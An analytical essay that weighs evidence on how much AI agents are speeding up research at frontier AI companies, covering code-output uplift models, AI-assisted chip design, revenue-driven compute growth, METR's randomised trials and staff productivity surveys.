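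OpenAI's fuller account, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), compares the time that agents spend running with the time that people spend working. Before June 2026, the agents' total was smaller. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every human workday. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents' hours overtook employees' hours at Anthropic in March, and that by August the agents its employees direct were working six times as many hours as the employees.

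However, hours don't reliably measure how much work an agent does, because it might do a day's work in an hour or spend that hour waiting for a program to finish. Business Today also reports that agents at Anthropic spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. If the company's sixfold figure includes this waiting, agents were active for only a little over one hour for each human hour.

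Spending is harder to inflate with idle time. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. In OpenAI's chart, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes it, the median was close to zero in February, reached about $150 in June, and climbed steeply from late July. He guesses that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the jump partly reflects enthusiasm for a better model, and perhaps also a higher price per token. Since April 2026, Anthropic's monthly internal use of Claude, also valued at customer prices, has exceeded its monthly payroll, excluding pay in shares. Running the models presumably costs each company less than it charges customers.

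OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of the company's research compute used to run coding models for its own staff grew 100-fold in six months, which means it started at 1 per cent or less. Even so, I find this better evidence than the token counts, because chips that run coding agents can't run experiments at the same time. A company that keeps moving chips from experiments to coding agents probably expects a benefit. Individual researchers have less reason to be careful about how much they use AI, because OpenAI sets no limits on their use. OpenAI warns that such adoption figures do not by themselves measure research progress, and it also sells the product whose use it is reporting.

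Some of OpenAI's records measure research more directly. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly over that period, which would have raised the number even without agents. The company also sorted its agents' tokens by type of work. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and the monitoring of runs have grown noticeably since. High-level planning remains a tiny fraction. It would be a small share even if AI did all of it, because a decision to abandon a research direction takes one sentence while the code to pursue it takes thousands of lines. Token shares are therefore a poor measure of who makes the decisions. OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas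 to pursue is more useful for that question.

The drop in requests for human technical help at OpenAI seems more convincing to me. Several teams held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal technical support channel also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel staffed by people. Nobody had a reason to inflate these numbers, and they suggest that agents have taken over help that researchers needed.

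OpenAI also uses an automated classifier to judge whether its agents succeed, and finds that success rates mostly rose between January and July 2026. The figures come from a random 2 per cent of conversations, according to the LessWrong thread on *Research acceleration*. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Anthropic would count a session that needed correcting as a failure, so the two companies' success rates are not directly comparable.

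Descriptions of single tasks can also make AI's contribution sound larger than it was. In July OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, after a researcher gave it a fairly vague instruction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI employee Jason Liu then explained that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own training. Sol had to adapt the setup and run the job, which Liu thought would have taken two senior researchers perhaps an extra two weeks. Saving a month of senior labour is impressive, but it is much less than inventing a way to train a model.

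### From eight times the code to faster research

Suppose a researcher used to spend half of the working week on coding and half on everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. If coding becomes 8 times as fast and nothing else changes, a project that took 100 hours now takes 50 hours of other work and 6.25 hours of coding. Research speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8

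This is Amdahl's law again, and even instant coding would only raise the factor to 2.

Kwa gets a much higher number from the same inputs. He uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

With 8 times as much code and the same amount of other work, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Each doubling of code multiplies research output by about 1.4, however much code there already is.

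The two calculations differ in whether code can substitute for other work. In the first, every project needs a fixed amount of code and of other work, so extra code is useless unless the researcher also does more planning and interpreting. In Kwa's version, extra code can replace some of that planning and interpreting. For example, a researcher who can easily get eight versions of an experiment coded might try them all instead of thinking hard about which is most promising.

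The first calculation also has a problem, because coding 8 times as fast is not the same as producing 8 times as much code. If each project needs as much code as before and researchers finish 1.8 times as many projects, they will write only 1.8 times as much code, but Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much. If the mix is fixed, most of the extra code must be padding or code that no project needed. Kwa instead assumes that engineers spend their time sensibly, so the code they choose to produce is worth producing.

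He then varies how easily code can replace other work. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 when inputs must be used in a fixed mix and 1 in a Cobb-Douglas production function. Every row in the table below is consistent with an eightfold rise in code.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
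|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because the coding speed-up and the share of time spent coding offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding enormously faster to produce that much code. If it is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a modest speed-up is enough. Kwa rejects the first row because he doubts that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5 per cent of their time on code. An eightfold rise in code is impossible with an elasticity of zero.

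This stability is partly luck. Kwa explains that the estimate is least sensitive to the elasticity when code output has grown by a factor of about 7.4 (e²), and 8 happens to be close to that. If I put Anthropic's later figure of 45 into the same formulas, the uplift is 3.7 with an elasticity of 0.5, 6.7 with 1, and 12 with 2. With the fixed mix it stays just under 2. So as the company produces more code, the volume of code becomes a less reliable measure of the speed of research.

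All these estimates also depend on the guess that coding was half the job. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median answer of the people he asked. Narayanan guessed a third for software engineering in general. With that share, the fixed mix gives 1.4 and Cobb-Douglas gives 2.

### What the extra code is worth

Kwa's estimate assumes that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line in 2024. One reason to doubt this is that AI tends to write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's early-2025 trial with open-source developers, finished pieces of work contained somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when developers could use AI. If Claude's code is 1.83 times as long, a central value that Kwa calls sketchy, Anthropic's eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold. Kwa doubts that length explains much more than a factor of two, because most of the company's code was already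 AI-written when output was 2.5 times the old level, and output has more than tripled since then.

Staff may also be producing code that was not worth writing before. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Such work has some value, but less than the code people used to write by hand. To allow for this, Kwa built a version of the model in which AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code. If half of coding time used to go to each, an eightfold rise in output could mean that staff write unimportant code 23 times as fast and important code only 2.8 times as fast. The uplift then falls to about 2.5, or between 2.3 and 2.7 under other splits that he finds plausible. Correcting for longer code as well lowers it to about 2.

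People may also generate code because they enjoy it. Kwa's method relies on researchers dividing their time in the way that most helps their research. If they don't, the volume of code is much weaker evidence of its value.

His colleague Nate Rush agrees that a twofold uplift is plausible, but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single metric. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value, which leaves closer to 2.5 times as much real code. The Cobb-Douglas formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. He also distrusts the average because Anthropic divides by everyone who contributed code in the past twelve months, and that group is changing. Managers, for example, now submit twice as many code changes as before. Kwa thinks this probably matters little, and still puts the uplift from coding agents at around 2.5.

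I'm inclined to agree with Rush about how far to rely on the number. Modest, plausible corrections are enough to lower the answer from 2.8 to 1.6, and Anthropic could settle several of them with data it already has.

### Review as the new limit

Both formulas hold the rest of the job fixed, but more code can create more work for people. In the 100-hour project, 10 of the 50 hours of other work might have gone to reviewing code. If AI writes twice as many lines for the same purpose and people review them at the old speed, review takes 20 hours. The project then takes 6.25 hours of coding, 20 of review and 40 of other work, so the speed-up drops from 1.8 to 1.5.

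Code review at Anthropic already lags behind coding, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

Supervising AI also takes time. Setting up, directing and checking AI systems made up 10 per cent of interactive sessions at Anthropic in autumn 2025 and 22 per cent in spring 2026. Employees also spend 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year earlier, which the company links to the importance of trust and accountability between people. One engineer compared managing several copies of Claude to minding children who all come with questions and expect equal attention.

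### From researchers to the whole company

Speeding up researchers speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because research also needs compute. Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of progress is researcher uplift to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in compute to the power 0.45. With compute held fixed, an uplift of 2.8 makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, and the fixed-mix uplift of 1.8 makes it 1.4 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa uses this formula to reconcile his estimate with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had brought the company "well short" of a doubling in the overall pace of its progress.

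Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a lower figure that February. He guessed in an interview, quoted in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more*, that coding models provided a total speed-up of perhaps 15 to 20 per cent, up from 5 per cent six months earlier. Code output had already reached 2.5 times its old level by the end of 2025, and Kwa's and Greenblatt's formulas would convert that to a speed-up of nearly 30 per cent. Amodei was speaking off the cuff, but he knew far more about the company than how many lines of code it merged, so the formulas may well have overestimated the speed-up at that point.

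By Amodei's estimates, AI's contribution at least tripled in half a year. For the loop gain, this growth matters more than the level of the contribution. Some of the growth probably came from staff learning to use tools they already had, and that source will run out once everyone uses them well.

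## AI in chip design, data centres and the financing of hardware

Kwa's conversion from faster researchers to faster progress holds compute fixed, but AI can also increase a company's compute. It can make existing chips work faster, help engineers design better chips, and bring in revenue to buy more of them. These gains all feed back into better models, though that may take anywhere from days to years.

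### How long hardware gains take to return

Improvements to low-level code feed back into AI research fastest. Engineers can swap in a faster kernel as soon as they have tested it, so the next training run may benefit within days or weeks. The same is true of the software that assigns jobs to machines in a data centre.

A new chip takes much longer. Engineers first describe the circuit in register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which specifies how data moves through the chip at each tick of its clock. They verify this code in simulation, turn it into a physical layout of components and wires, and send the finished layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. The factory needs months to make the first chips, which engineers then test, often correcting the design. The company then has to mass-produce the chips and install them in data centres with enough power and cooling. If existing factories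 are full, making more chips requires new factories, which take years to build.

Design mistakes are common and expensive. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14 per cent of chip projects produced a working chip on the first manufacturing run, and 75 per cent ran late. The figures are self-reported, and a design-tool vendor sponsored the survey.

Google's AI system AlphaChip produced 25 of the layouts in Trillium, a version of the company's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Google sent Trillium's final design for manufacturing in October 2022, and the chip was still the latest public TPU in November 2024. Help with chip design can therefore take two years or more to reach the models that run on the chip, which limits how quickly a feedback loop can compound.

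### Getting more from existing chips

The best-documented gains on existing chips come from AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It uses Google's Gemini models to propose changes to a program. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best versions go into a database for the models to build on.

According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the agent sped up an important kernel in Gemini by 23 per cent, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. This is a real feedback loop, because Gemini models improved the training of Gemini models, but the kernel was a small part of the job. A program that runs 23 per cent faster takes about 19 per cent less time, so the kernel must have accounted for about 5 per cent of training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved.

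AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, another widely used kernel, by up to 32.5 per cent, but Google gave no figure for the effect on a whole training run. AlphaEvolve's improvement to data-centre scheduling recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide compute.

These savings are worth a lot of money to Google but add little to the pace of AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given capability about threefold a year. At that rate, a 1 per cent saving equals just over three days of ordinary progress, and AI would have to find about 110 savings of that size every year to match the existing trend. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, which adds 0.7 per cent in about two days.

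The time saved on engineering may matter more in the long run. Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve reduced kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. A year later, *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had taken two days to find better rules for what to keep in a chip's fast memory, work that had taken people months. If such searches keep getting cheaper, companies will try them on thousands of components that were never worth an expert's time, though many of the gains will be tiny.

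In 2025 AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication, the main calculation in neural networks, and Google put the change into a forthcoming TPU. By May 2026 Google was regularly using the agent to optimise its next generation of TPUs. Google hasn't said how much faster this has made the chips.

### AlphaChip and the argument over its results

Google was using AI to design its chips years before AlphaEvolve. AlphaChip, introduced in 2020, treats chip layout as a game in which it places circuit components one at a time on an empty grid and receives a reward based on the quality of the finished layout. It trains on blocks from older chips before it starts on a new one. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says that AlphaChip produces a layout in hours, while people need weeks or months. Google used it to lay out 10 blocks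 of the TPU v5e, 15 of the v5p and 25 of Trillium.

Researchers dispute whether AlphaChip beats older software. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tested it against human experts, a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and applies an increasingly strict test for keeping them. In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), AlphaChip's creators Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean objected that the critics had skipped the practice phase, used a twentieth as many processes to gather experience, stopped training too early and tested on outdated chip technology.

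Cheng and colleagues then ran new tests in which they started from Google's pre-trained model, trained it for longer and included more modern designs. They still concluded that simulated annealing and human experts did better with far less computing. On one 7-nanometre processor design, AlphaChip took 36 hours with eight graphics chips, while a commercial tool from Cadence took less than three minutes. The Cadence layout needed 17 per cent less wiring but was somewhat worse on timing.

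Google has contrary evidence from a blind internal comparison on 20 blocks in 2020, in which AlphaChip beat one commercial tool 13 times and another 15 times. Outsiders can't check these results because the vendors' licences forbid Google to publish the details. Goldie and colleagues also argue that the TPU team would never have risked a multi-billion-dollar project to make a research paper look good. That is a good reason to believe the layouts were good enough to use, but it is weaker evidence that no other tool could have matched them. Although the dispute is bitter, it has limited bearing on the feedback loop, because even a perfect layout tool would cut only weeks from a project that takes years.

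### Agents that design whole chips

The newest systems attempt much more of the design work. In March, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) reported in *Design Conductor* that their agent had turned a 219-word specification into a complete processor layout in 12 hours, without human help. The processor was about as fast as a cheap Intel chip from 2011. Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) described an improved agent that designed an accelerator for running AI models in about 80 hours. It also acknowledged the complaint that the models behind the earlier result may have seen open-source processors of the same type during training.

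Architect Labs, a startup in Palo Alto, went from a written specification to a working prototype of an AI accelerator, Redwood, in less than two weeks, according to iXBT's *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026). The prototype ran on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture, so the company didn't have to wait for a factory to make it. It generated 12 tokens a second with a small language model, while a comparable Nvidia product generated 28 at four times the clock speed. Architect Labs projects that a manufactured Redwood would be faster than Nvidia's chip, but nobody has made one yet. The company also let the language model running on Redwood search for improvements to its own operations, and it found a few. The company calls this an early form of recursive self-improvement, but that seems overstated because the result was a small model tuning some code.

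In November the same company announced Frostbite, a processor with a new architecture that its agents had designed. In simulation it did 4.59 times as much work per watt as an existing processor core that the company wouldn't name. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* reports that the ratio was about 6 on the ten programs used to tune the design and 3.83 on the fifteen held back for the final test. The lower figure is a better guide to how the design would perform on other programs, though the result could still change when the chip is manufactured.

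OpenAI's Jalapeño is stronger evidence because the chip exists. OpenAI designed it with help from its coding agent Codex and went from the first RTL code to tape-out in nine months. Richard Ho, the company's head of hardware, told Tom's Hardware (*‘This is how AI should be used’*) that this used to take 18 months to two years. That baseline is Ho's rough memory of other projects, so the comparison can't separate the effect of Codex from that of a talented team or an easier chip. Ho also stressed the importance of good engineers. Getting from concept to public announcement still took nearly two years. A later revision of the chip improved performance per watt by up to 25 per cent.

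Companies that sell chip-design software claim far larger gains, mostly on narrower tasks. The examples below come from Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*.

| Company | Claimed gain | Work covered | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | More than 40-fold | One verification loop, from five weeks to under a day | Not stated |
| Synopsys | Up to 50-fold | Time to validated RTL, compared with its own workflow without agents | Synopsys |
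| Synopsys | 2-fold, sometimes 5-fold | Specification to verified RTL, normally four to six months for a team | Synopsys |
| Fujitsu | 10 to 30 per cent | Writing RTL | Fujitsu |
| Empyrean | Four weeks to one | One layout task | Its chairman |

The claimed gains are smaller when the task is bigger or a customer does the measuring. Halving a stage that takes four to six months saves two to three months, which is useful but doesn't halve the time to a finished chip. Cadence's figure is also partly a forecast, because Cadence says in its announcement, printed in Express Computer as *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design, powered by NVIDIA*, that Nvidia's engineers "will use" the agents.

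Agents do best in the early stages of chip design, where the design is code and a simulator returns a clear pass or fail. Even there, verifying the design is hard to automate. *AgentDV* (2026), which describes a verification agent, calls verification a major bottleneck that remains highly manual. In physical design, one run of a tool can take days or weeks, so a faster agent still spends most of its time waiting. Wang adds that agents can produce more variants than the available tools and engineers can inspect, and that generating more may then even slow the rate at which a team accepts good designs.

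People also still make most of the major decisions. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote and tested a processor's code, while a person set the goals, suggested the main architectural directions, approved the work and decided when to stop.

No company seems to publish an AI share of hardware work comparable to Anthropic's share of code. Google's counts of AlphaChip layouts come closest, but they leave out the rest of the chip. Wang concludes that there is no comparable public record of how quickly teams complete acceptable design changes, and warns against multiplying vendors' speed-ups together. Research papers don't supply this evidence either. Shen, Huang and Dong (2026), in *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, find that most methods deal with a single stage, and that nobody has tested the link between AI-designed accelerators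 and the kernels that run on them. OpenAI used Codex for both the accelerator and its kernels with Jalapeño, so practice may be ahead of the published research.

### What Moore's law shows

Computers have helped people design better computers for decades. Engineers were using software to check circuits in the 1980s and later wrote programs that generate whole families of chips. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is therefore a good test case for what happens when a technology contributes to its own improvement.

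*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, found that the density of computer chips kept doubling at a steady rate, but that each doubling eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Better computers did not make chip progress accelerate, and it would have slowed down without the extra researchers.

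The number of researchers (n) rose 18-fold over four decades, or about 7 per cent a year, while chip density (G) doubled every two years, or about 35 per cent a year. Chip density therefore grew about five times as fast, so in the formula for a damped loop, G = pn / (1 − g), where G and n are growth rates, p / (1 − g) is about 5. This fits a return to research (p) of 5 and a loop gain (g) of zero, which would mean computers contributed nothing, but it also fits a return of 2.5 and a gain of 0.5, which would mean they contributed a lot. The historical growth rates don't fit a gain above one, because growth would then have sped up.

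Unlike earlier design tools, AI could do some of the inventing. Circuit simulators did calculations that engineers specified, but people still had to invent new transistors and manufacturing methods. If AI takes over more and more of the inventing, the loop gain can rise, which apparently never happened with chips. Better algorithms also spread within weeks, while a better transistor may need a new factory.

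On the other hand, AI research also seems to be running out of easy ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of software and AI algorithms which also find that past discoveries don't keep progress accelerating without additional feedback. Moore's law is therefore good evidence that a technology can help to improve itself for decades without taking off, but it doesn't show what would happen once machines do most of the research.

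### How revenue buys more compute

The chip industry could afford 18 times as many researchers largely because better chips brought in more money. AI companies have a similar investment loop, in which better models earn more revenue, which pays for more compute to train better models. This loop can speed up progress even if AI does no research.

The investment loop also has a gain. Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in capabilities raises revenue by 0.3 per cent, that compute grows in proportion to revenue, and that 1 per cent more training compute raises capabilities by 2 per cent. The gain is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so the loop can't sustain an acceleration alone. But in the model of Cunningham and colleagues, this gain is added to that of the research loop, which was 0.5 in the earlier example. The total is 1.1, so the two loops can sustain an acceleration together even though each is damped on its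 own. Revenue that pays for experiments and research agents would raise the total further.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing 8-fold a year. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026. That pace would produce 81-fold growth over a full year, though Todd thinks a shortage of compute makes this unlikely.

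The rising growth rate may partly reflect the changing mix of companies. Todd puts OpenAI's usual growth at 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's at 10-fold. If one company starts with 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year while its rival grows 10-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate changes. Once the faster company has most of the revenue, the combined growth rate can rise much further only if that company's own growth rate rises.

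Revenue also has to be turned into chips, but the stock of AI chips, though growing a fast 3.3-fold a year, is growing much more slowly than revenue, which grew at an 8-fold pace in early 2026. Todd reports that the price of renting compute, which used to fall by about 30 per cent a year, rose by 30 per cent in four months. When prices rise like this, part of the new revenue goes on higher prices for the same chips.

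A single company can get around the shortage for a while by outbidding its rivals for existing chips, which may take only weeks. The industry as a whole has to wait for new factories and data centres, so slower progress at other companies may offset part of one company's acceleration.

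## Surveys and randomised trials of how much AI speeds up researchers

Code volume gives only an indirect estimate of how much faster AI makes researchers. A more direct method is to let people use AI for some of their work, forbid it for the rest, and compare how long the work takes. METR has tried this twice with software developers. Nobody seems to have published such a trial with researchers at a frontier AI company, so the main evidence about them is self-reported.

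### METR's trial with early-2025 tools

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 open-source developers. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. One developer, Domenic, worked on jsdom, which recreates most of a web browser's engine in JavaScript.

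Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers worked on 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and reported how long they spent on each, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. METR paid them $150 an hour.

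Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of nearly 40 per cent. On these figures, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it had taken 80, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

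Developers defined each task before the coin flip, so they couldn't look more productive by writing longer code or splitting one job into several. Becker and colleagues cite field experiments that found 14 to 51 per cent more output with AI, but those experiments counted lines of code or contributions, which can rise without any real gain. They also cite a laboratory experiment that found a 56 per cent speed-up, but the task was to build a very basic web server, and AI models had probably seen many similar programs in training.

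But METR's trial was small, and its setting was hard for AI. The developers already knew their code thoroughly, the projects had strict quality standards, and only 44 per cent had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear evidence on the other ten. They warn against concluding that AI is useless in other settings, or that later models won't help in this one. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and thought it would be a mistake to cite the result even three months later.

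The slowdown was measured with tools from the first half of 2025, so it doesn't show how fast developers are now. The gap between developers' perceived and measured speed is more relevant today, because most later estimates of uplift inside AI companies rely on people's own impressions.

### Why the follow-up became unreliable

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new recruits took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable evidence of the real speed-up.

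The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had made this worse by cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the participants said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

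For example, suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, and one task that AI cuts from 20 hours to 2. If the developer leaves the long task out of the trial, METR will find no speed-up. If the developer includes it, the total falls from 38 hours to 20, so the work goes almost twice as fast. But this assumes that the developer would have spent 20 hours on that task without AI. If the developer would have skipped it, AI has added one finished task but saved no time.

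It also became hard to record how many hours each task took, because developers who ran several AI agents would often start an unrelated job while they waited. In METR's (2026) transcript study of seven of its own staff, the person with the largest estimated time savings had more than two main agents running at once on average, while the others had between one and one and a half. This suggests that an experiment that times one task after another can miss much of the benefit of running agents in parallel.

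METR thinks the tasks and people missing from its trial probably made AI look less useful than it was, and that developers were faster in early 2026 than a year before, though by an unknown amount. It has considered running shorter, better-paid experiments and giving everyone the same tasks. It could also assign each person to work either always or never with AI, which would stop people from picking tasks to suit the trial. But that would deter even more people who refuse to work without AI, and their number will grow as the tools improve.

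### What workers say about themselves

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and startup founders. It asked in three ways how much AI increased the value of their work. For example, participants estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them. The median estimates for these questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI as without it. When METR asked about speed, the median estimate was 3 times as fast.

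The respondents were not a representative sample. METR found them through GitHub, universities, social media and its staff's own contacts, and only about 2 per cent of those it emailed replied. Their answers were also less consistent than METR had hoped, since two of the value questions should have produced roughly the same number but didn't. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had given at least two value estimates of 10 or more. Two had public work that METR could check, and METR is confident that both overstated their gains.

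METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them either more accurate or too cautious. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

As a rough check on the answers, METR asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median was 29 per cent of their salary, which suggests they find the tools very useful. But METR had Claude guess the salaries, and some people offered more than their estimated pay. Employees also have little reason to pay for a gain that goes mostly to their employer.

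Looking back, the median participant thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Developers in METR's trial held a similar belief at about the same time. They thought AI had cut their working time by 20 per cent, which is a speed-up of 1.25 times, but METR measured a slowdown. The survey could still be right, because the two groups did different work and value is not the same as speed. But its similarity to the developers' estimate is poor evidence that it is right, since the developers were wrong.

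Anthropic's staff report much larger gains, and their estimates have risen quickly.

| When | Who answered | Reported productivity compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5 times |
| Early 2026 | 16 staff, about Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3 to 8 times, with a mean of 2.5 |
| March 2026 | 130 research staff, about Mythos Preview | Median of 4 times |
| A few months before October 2026 | Staff in informal polls, about Mythos 5 | About 6 times |
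| October 2026 | Staff in informal polls, about the best internal model | About 12 times on average |

The August 2025 figure comes from The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. For the March 2026 poll, Anthropic asked staff how much they produced using Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been doing anyway. The company believes the true gain was somewhat lower than fourfold, because many people may not have thought carefully about the question and METR has shown that developers can overestimate such gains. It still finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

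The twelvefold figure is the weakest. The Indian Express reports that it comes from polls on Anthropic's Slack and applies to people using the company's most capable internal model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, which saw the polls while investigating the company, treated them as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it "hard to say exactly how much".

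### A survey that could err in the other direction

Staff don't always have a reason to exaggerate what AI can do. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. A yes would have implied a higher level of risk and had consequences for the company's safety policy.

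METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the most sceptical answer available in a survey of Anthropic staff was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so someone who thought the chance was 40 per cent would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Staff read at the start of the survey that Anthropic would use their answers to help rule the higher risk level in or out, and a label above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might lead people to understate what the model could do.

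Five people initially gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them individually, and afterwards reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but noted that people might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. It also noted that Anthropic hadn't followed up with the people who gave reassuring answers. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no.

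METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model. It also pointed out that full automation is the wrong threshold for judging the pace of progress, because research could speed up enormously while people still chose its direction.

### Faster work and more valuable work

METR's participants reported a threefold gain in speed but at most a twofold gain in value. METR (2026) explains such gaps by distinguishing the tasks people did before they had AI from the tasks they choose once they have it. Under some simplifying assumptions,

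uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Suppose a researcher used to spend 4 hours of a 40-hour week making two charts by hand. With AI, each chart takes 6 minutes, so the same week's work takes 36.2 hours and the uplift on old tasks is only 1.1. But because charts are now so quick to make, the researcher makes 40 of them a week, which again takes 4 hours. Without AI, the new week's work would have taken 116 hours, 80 for the charts and 36 for everything else, so the uplift on new tasks is 2.9.

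The gain in value is between these two numbers. It is at least 1.1, because the researcher could have done the old work and spent the saved hours on something else, but presumably preferred to make the extra charts. It is at most 2.9, because someone with 116 hours and no AI could have made all the same charts, but would probably have found a better use for the time. Economists have the same problem when they measure the cost of living, because people buy more of whatever becomes cheaper.

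Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, use the term "Cadillac tasks" for work whose speed-up greatly exceeds the increase in value, like the extra charts. Such tasks make up a substantial part of what people do with AI. In Anthropic's August 2025 survey, staff said they would not otherwise have done 27 per cent of their Claude-assisted work. In METR's transcript study, one person reviewed eight of their own code contributions and judged that without AI they would not have made about three and a half of them, which accounted for almost half of the estimated working time.

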